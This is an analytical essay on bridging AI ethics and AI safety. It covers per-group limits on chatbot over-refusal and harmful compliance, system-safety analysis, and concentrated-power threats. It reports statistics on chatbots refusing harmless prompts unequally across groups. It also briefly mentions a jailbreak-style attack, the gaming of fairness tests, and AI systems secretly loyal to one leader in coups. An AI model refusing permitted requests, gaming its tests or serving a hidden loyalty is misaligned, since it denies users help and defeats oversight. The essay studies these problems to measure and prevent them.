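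Ethics and safety researchers both study misleading benchmarks, undocumented training data, malicious use and models that fail when conditions change, but often for different reasons. For example, ethics researchers mostly want explanations of a model's decisions so that people can hold someone accountable after a failure, whereas safety researchers want them to prevent the failure. Their methods also differ. Ethics researchers often involve affected people in design, which safety researchers almost never do, and safety researchers monitor the reasoning that models write out before answering, which the ethics papers don't examine.

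This is decent evidence that shared problems exist, but not that joint work on them would succeed. One of the two researchers sorted all 3,550 papers by title and abstract, and two papers on benchmarks may have little else in common. The researchers also set aside conflicts in which one side can gain only if the other loses. A court choosing between 50 more offences and a wide gap in wrongful detentions faces such a conflict. They accept that confrontation may be better where compromise would weaken oversight. Bridging is more promising for failures that both sides already want to fix, such as a guardrail that makes too many mistakes.

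### Two limits for every group

Suppose a chatbot refuses 2% of harmless questions on average. That could mean 2% for everyone. It could also mean 21% for a group that makes up 5% of users and 1% for the rest, because

$$0.05 \times 21\% + 0.95 \times 1\% = 2\%$$

If the developer then halves the rate for the majority, the average falls to about 1.5%. The developer can report progress even though nothing has improved for the minority.

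A disaggregated safety evaluation prevents this by setting a limit on each kind of error for every group. With $\text{ORR}_g$ as the over-refusal rate for group $g$ and $\text{HCR}_g$ as its harmful compliance rate, the chatbot passes only if

$$\max_g \text{ORR}_g \le \alpha \quad\text{and}\quad \max_g \text{HCR}_g \le \beta$$

Both limits are needed, because a chatbot could satisfy $\alpha$ alone by answering everything and $\beta$ alone by refusing everything. The limits apply to the worst group's rate, not to the gap between groups, so the developer gains nothing by making the chatbot worse for the groups it serves better.

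An evaluator could proceed in five steps:

1. Choose the harms and the groups, with help from people in those groups.
2. Write harmless and harmful prompts for each group, keeping topics and difficulty as similar as possible.
3. Label each response as a refusal, a safe answer or an unsafe answer, and mark those that misunderstood the prompt.
4. Calculate both error rates for each group, with margins of error.
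5. Compare the worst rates with limits set in advance, and retest after every change to the model.

In the first step, "group" can mean the people a prompt mentions or the people who use the system. Al Hasan and Biswas compared groups mentioned in prompts, so their audit shows what happens when someone asks about Judaism, but not how a chatbot treats Jewish users, who mostly ask about other things. The 5% group in the invented example consists of users, so an evaluator would need questions that its members really ask, in their own dialect or language.

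*RedVox* (2026), a joint test of safety and fairness in speech models, initially included a label for refusal, but the researchers dropped it from their main results. Models rarely refuse when someone asks them to agree with a stereotype. The ideal answer is to argue against the stereotype, but the label would have counted that as failing to refuse. The researchers also added a label for whether the response related to the request, since a speech model can misinterpret the audio.

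The fourth step can require many prompts because harmful answers are rare. An over-refusal rate of 21% will show up clearly in 100 prompts. But if a model gives no harmful answers to $n$ harmful prompts, an evaluator can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about $3/n$. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 harmful prompts for each group. AfriGuard, the African safety test, has about 2,000 prompts in each language, roughly half of them harmful, so a model that gave no harmful answers in a language would only be shown to have a rate below about 0.3%.

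Testing many groups also produces false alarms. Suppose a chatbot refuses exactly 2% of harmless prompts for each of 20 groups, and an evaluator tries 100 prompts per group. There is a 65% chance that at least one group will appear to have a refusal rate of 5% or more. The evaluator should therefore retest the worst group on new prompts before blaming the developer.

A joint test can also show that making the guardrail stricter or more lenient won't solve the problem. A team that checked only one kind of error would miss this and keep moving the threshold. The imaginary guardrail from earlier gives harmless requests an average danger score of 0 and harmful ones 2, and adds 0.5 if a request mentions a certain religion. Suppose it may refuse at most 20% of harmless requests that mention the religion and let through at most 20% of harmful requests that don't mention it. The first limit requires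 a threshold of at least 1.34, and the second requires one of at most 1.16. No threshold meets both limits, so the developer has to remove the bias or build a guardrail that separates harmful from harmless requests better.

### What joint tests of guardrails have found

Al Hasan and Biswas's audit comes close to this method, and its results give a reason to measure both errors for the same group. Llama-3.1-8B refused harmless prompts about Jewish people more often than those about any other group, yet it complied with 0.19% of the hateful prompts about them, compared with 0.04% of those about Muslims and 0.11% overall. Rates this small don't prove that Jewish people were less protected, but they show that evaluators can't assume a group is better protected from hateful content when the model refuses more harmless prompts about it.

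The audit also found that models from one developer tend to make the same mistakes over several generations. Between Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, over-refusal on the ToxiGen prompts rose from 6.62% to 8.61%, while harmful compliance stayed below 0.12%. Al Hasan and Biswas suspect that the goals of safety training matter more than a model's design or size. If so, a developer that never measures over-refusal may keep building models that over-refuse.

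Unequal protection can be a security weakness as well as a fairness problem. Khorramrouz and Levy found that chatbots protect some groups better than others, then devised an attack that makes models comply with harmful requests more often. This weakness is dangerous because someone who obtains an insult about one nationality can often just replace the name, so a security team has reason to close the gap even if it doesn't care about fairness.

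### Hazards outside the model

In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. Its software had failed to identify her as she crossed outside a crosswalk. A disaggregated evaluation might have exposed that weakness, just as separate miss rates expose a detector's weakness with children. But Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, also examine how Uber ran the test, because the company was testing an unfinished product on public roads and should have expected it to fail. The operator in the car was there to prevent accidents but was distracted by a phone. Managers could review operators' behaviour afterwards but rarely did. The National Transportation Safety Board criticised the company's "inadequate safety culture".

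Raji and Dobbe found a similar pattern in a fatal Tesla crash in Florida in 2016. The car's software didn't distinguish the white side of a truck from the sky. The driver could have taken over but relied too heavily on the automation, and the car's steering wheel monitoring didn't work well as a check on his attention. In both cases a safeguard existed, but the people it depended on did not use it as its designers intended.

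System safety is the branch of engineering that studies such failures. Its practitioners treat safety as an emergent property, which arises from how machines, people and organisations interact, so nobody can find it by inspecting one part. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies this idea to AI, drawing on the work of the engineer Nancy Leveson. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) uses it to distinguish safety from reliability. Airlines can fly safely with unreliable weather forecasts because pilots get new measurements and train for sudden changes. A perfectly reliable face-recognition system can still be dangerous if its owners want to persecute a minority.

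The usual method is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) adapted it to AI and tried it on three systems. One was a Dutch program, then in development, that would warn doctors when a premature baby might be getting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

| Step | What the analyst does | In the sepsis case |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Losses and hazards | Lists what people could lose and the conditions that could lead to it | A baby could die or a family could lose its privacy; one hazard is a doctor making the wrong diagnosis |
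| 2. Control diagram | Draws who or what controls each part, and what feedback they receive | The doctor normally decides, but if the hospital requires doctors to follow the alert, the program in effect controls the doctor |
| 3. Unsafe control actions | Asks what happens if someone acts wrongly, fails to act, or acts at the wrong time or for the wrong length of time | The program gives a false alarm, or the doctor orders a blood test too late |
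| 4. Loss scenarios | Works out how this could come about, then writes requirements to prevent it | The doctor doesn't understand what triggered the alert, or the data team never learns what the model team needs |

An accuracy or fairness audit of the program alone could find nothing wrong, and a baby could still die because a doctor trusted the alert too much.

The same steps work for unequal refusals. Suppose a company's safety team makes its chatbot stricter after a scandal, and the chatbot starts refusing ordinary questions about Islam. The loss is the help that Muslim users no longer get. The control diagram would show that the safety team learns about harmful answers from news stories and complaints, but nobody hears about refusals because users who get no answer usually give up. Requiring the team to review a sample of refusals every week would supply the missing feedback. A disaggregated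 evaluation can measure how unequal the refusals are, but this kind of analysis is more likely to explain why nobody noticed the inequality.

Rismani and colleagues' other two cases were an automatic insulin pump and programs that turn text into images. For the image programs, they listed losses of diversity and accessibility alongside losses of quality and reputation. They counted it as an error both when a safety filter let harmful content through and when it blocked harmless content. They also identified an organisational hazard, in which the analyst responsible for safety requirements doesn't have time to review a dataset before launch. One analysis can therefore cover death, exclusion and rushed work.

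Their case studies show that analysts can apply the method to AI, but showing that it prevents harm would require following systems over time. The method also takes a lot of work. For the insulin pump alone, the lead author met researchers monthly for eight months. The result depends on who does the analysis, because an analyst who doesn't think of Hausa speakers won't list their losses. STPA also doesn't rank the losses it identifies, so it doesn't settle which should take priority. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) notes that researchers have produced many mathematical criteria for safety and fairness, but that their order of priority remains contested.

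People who disagree about catastrophe can still use the same method. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies STPA, a system safety method, to highly capable AI systems. One requirement in the paper is that safeguards always match or exceed a deployed model's actual capabilities and autonomy. In *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), Kroll, Smart and colleagues also build on system safety, but they reject questions about risk from AI in itself or from hypothetical future inventions because they think danger arises when parts interact within real systems. That doesn't seem a good reason to exclude the loss-of-control analysis, because a company that gives an agent more autonomy than its staff can supervise is also a real system.

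Dobbe calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron because nobody can judge a model's safety without knowing where people will use it. He is right that a test of the model can't establish safety, but it can still identify dangers. If a model refuses some groups of users more often than others, every business that builds on it will inherit the problem.

### Concentrated power as a shared problem

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh ask whether one framework could place biased algorithms and loss of control on a single scale that runs from unequal power to the loss of human agency. Concentrated power is a good test of this idea because fairness and safety researchers both already write about it. Four accounts show how far the two groups agree.

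In earlier work, Kasirzadeh contrasts a decisive catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent machine, with an accumulative one, in which manipulation, surveillance, economic disruption and other harms reinforce each other for years. These harms weaken institutions until a shock that society would once have survived causes a collapse.

Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) use the term "gradual disempowerment" to describe how ordinary people could lose their influence as AI systems replace them. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and that need fades if AI systems fill these roles more cheaply. Companies that profit from AI can then lobby for rules that favour still more AI.

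Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) examine AI-enabled coups. Anyone who seizes a country has so far needed many people to cooperate, and those people can refuse. AI systems built to obey one leader, whether openly or secretly, could replace those people.

The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the technology industry, argued in 2025 that a few companies already use their control of data, computing power and political access to weaken workers and the public. It added that promises of superhuman AI help them do this.

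| Account | Who is at risk | When | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulative risk | Particular groups first, then society as a whole | From now on, with collapse later | Deal with connected harms together, before they add up |
| Gradual disempowerment | Nearly everyone, perhaps including company owners in the end | As AI replaces human work | Measure human influence and protect it |
| AI-enabled coups | Citizens and rival institutions | Once AI can replace officials and soldiers | Train AI to refuse, check for secret loyalties, share access to powerful systems |
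| Corporate power | Workers and the public, especially people with little power | Now | Break up concentrated markets, organise workers, set strict rules |

The accounts agree that an important cause is AI's ability to remove the checks that come from needing other people's consent. None of them requires a machine with hostile aims of its own. In a coup, an AI system could do exactly what its owner wants, so it would pass a test of whether it follows instructions.

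If a city replaced 1,000 police officers with AI agents controlled by ten officials, an unlawful order that once required hundreds of officers would require at most ten people. Some of those officers might have refused or called a journalist. A critic of corporate and state power might worry about raids on striking workers this year, and a researcher who studies coups might worry about the arrest of opposition politicians in ten years. A system-safety analyst would draw the same control diagram for both and find the same hazard, that the agents carrying out an order cannot refuse it. Agents that reject unlawful orders, and records that an independent court can inspect, would reduce both dangers.

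The agreement weakens when the city has to decide whether to buy the agents at all. Davidson's team might accept them with strong enough safeguards. AI Now would be more likely to oppose the purchase and ask who profits from it. Another conflict is over how many organisations should have the most capable models. If only a few have them, governments can monitor those organisations more easily and fewer criminals get access, but the few become more powerful. Sharing access among several institutions reduces the danger of a coup, but the people the agents police may have no say in any of them.

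The evidence for these hazards also differs. AI Now can point to existing companies and contracts, although it is hard to measure how much harm the companies' power does. Gradual disempowerment and AI-enabled coups are forecasts. One assessment can list all these hazards, but people may still disagree about how likely the forecast ones are, and therefore about what to prevent first.

### Should "safety" cover both?

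Harding and Kirk-Giannini want the field to use "AI safety" for work on any harm from AI. Albergotti (2024), in *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, collects objections to such proposals. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about extinction from AI, wants separate names for preventing extinction and for making bank loans fair, since "it is usually wiser to think about different problems differently". Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute prefers that people say exactly what they are worried about, such as deepfakes. Albergotti himself argues by analogy that the American agency for workplace safety would do its job worse if it also had to prevent discrimination, retrain workers and cut carbon emissions.

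Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, replied that researchers and companies' trust and safety teams had always defined safety broadly, and that the British institute had narrowed the definition. Albergotti gives the opposite history, in which a small group worried about catastrophe had used the term for most of the previous decade. People evidently used the word in different ways, so its history doesn't determine how they should use it now.

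The political objection is more serious. In 2024, some people feared that conservatives would come to see all AI safety as "woke AI". The British and American governments later dropped bias as a topic for their safety institutes, which suggests that the fear was reasonable. But a narrow name protects only work on the harms it covers. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* makes the opposite political argument, that safety campaigners need a much larger coalition. It reports that a San Francisco protest against the AI race in March drew at most a couple of hundred people, though polls show widespread unease about AI. The article connects common worries about job loss and surveillance with gradual disempowerment and loss of control.

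Yudkowsky's point about names is compatible with joint testing. A garage can check a car's brakes and its exhaust in one visit without confusing crashes with pollution. Two harms belong in one assessment when the same part of a system causes both. A biased loan program and a model that helps to build a virus have little in common, so one team would gain little by testing them together. But a guardrail's two errors, blocking harmless content and allowing harmful content, depend on the same threshold, so separate teams that each try to reduce one will undo each other's work.

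Some engineers object that they can't build "justice" because ethics researchers' recommendations are often too vague to put into a model. Roytburg and Miller call this the scoping argument. Limits on each group's error rates are specific enough to answer this objection for refusals, but not for the city's police agents, where the main questions are who gives the orders and who can object.

### Justice as an item on a checklist

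Many critical scholars worry about making justice specific, because a company that has a limit for each group may treat fairness as a box to tick. Kroll and colleagues describe much auditing and documentation of models as "unvalidated risk-reduction rituals". They warn that people can come to perform risk management for its own sake, without asking whether it makes anyone safer.

The developers of the health-care algorithm that underestimated Black patients' needs were explicitly concerned about bias, yet they didn't see that predicting costs would introduce it. Boeing argued that a new subsystem in its 737 MAX was safe because it had worked in a military tanker. But it worked differently in the MAX, pilots didn't know about key differences, and fatal crashes followed. A chatbot company that relies on English test results when it launches in Nigeria would be making a similar mistake.

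Companies could also train a model on the prompts in a fairness test until it passes, while users who ask slightly different questions still get refusals. Outside evaluators can make this harder by keeping their prompts secret and replacing them regularly. If nobody measures fairness, critics lose a source of evidence, since campaigners against police face recognition relied partly on published error rates.

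People may not want a system even if it treats every group equally well, and a better test can't resolve that objection. Part of the answer is to include affected people in the first step of the analysis, when the possible losses are listed and before anyone has chosen what to measure. Rismani and colleagues say that listing losses first can't force an analyst to be thorough, but it makes omissions visible so that others can challenge them. Raji and Dobbe want affected communities to have meaningful ways to dissent. If residents of New Orleans had helped to list the losses from the police surveillance software, they might have included living under a system they never agreed to. Preventing that loss would have required an assessment that could stop the project.
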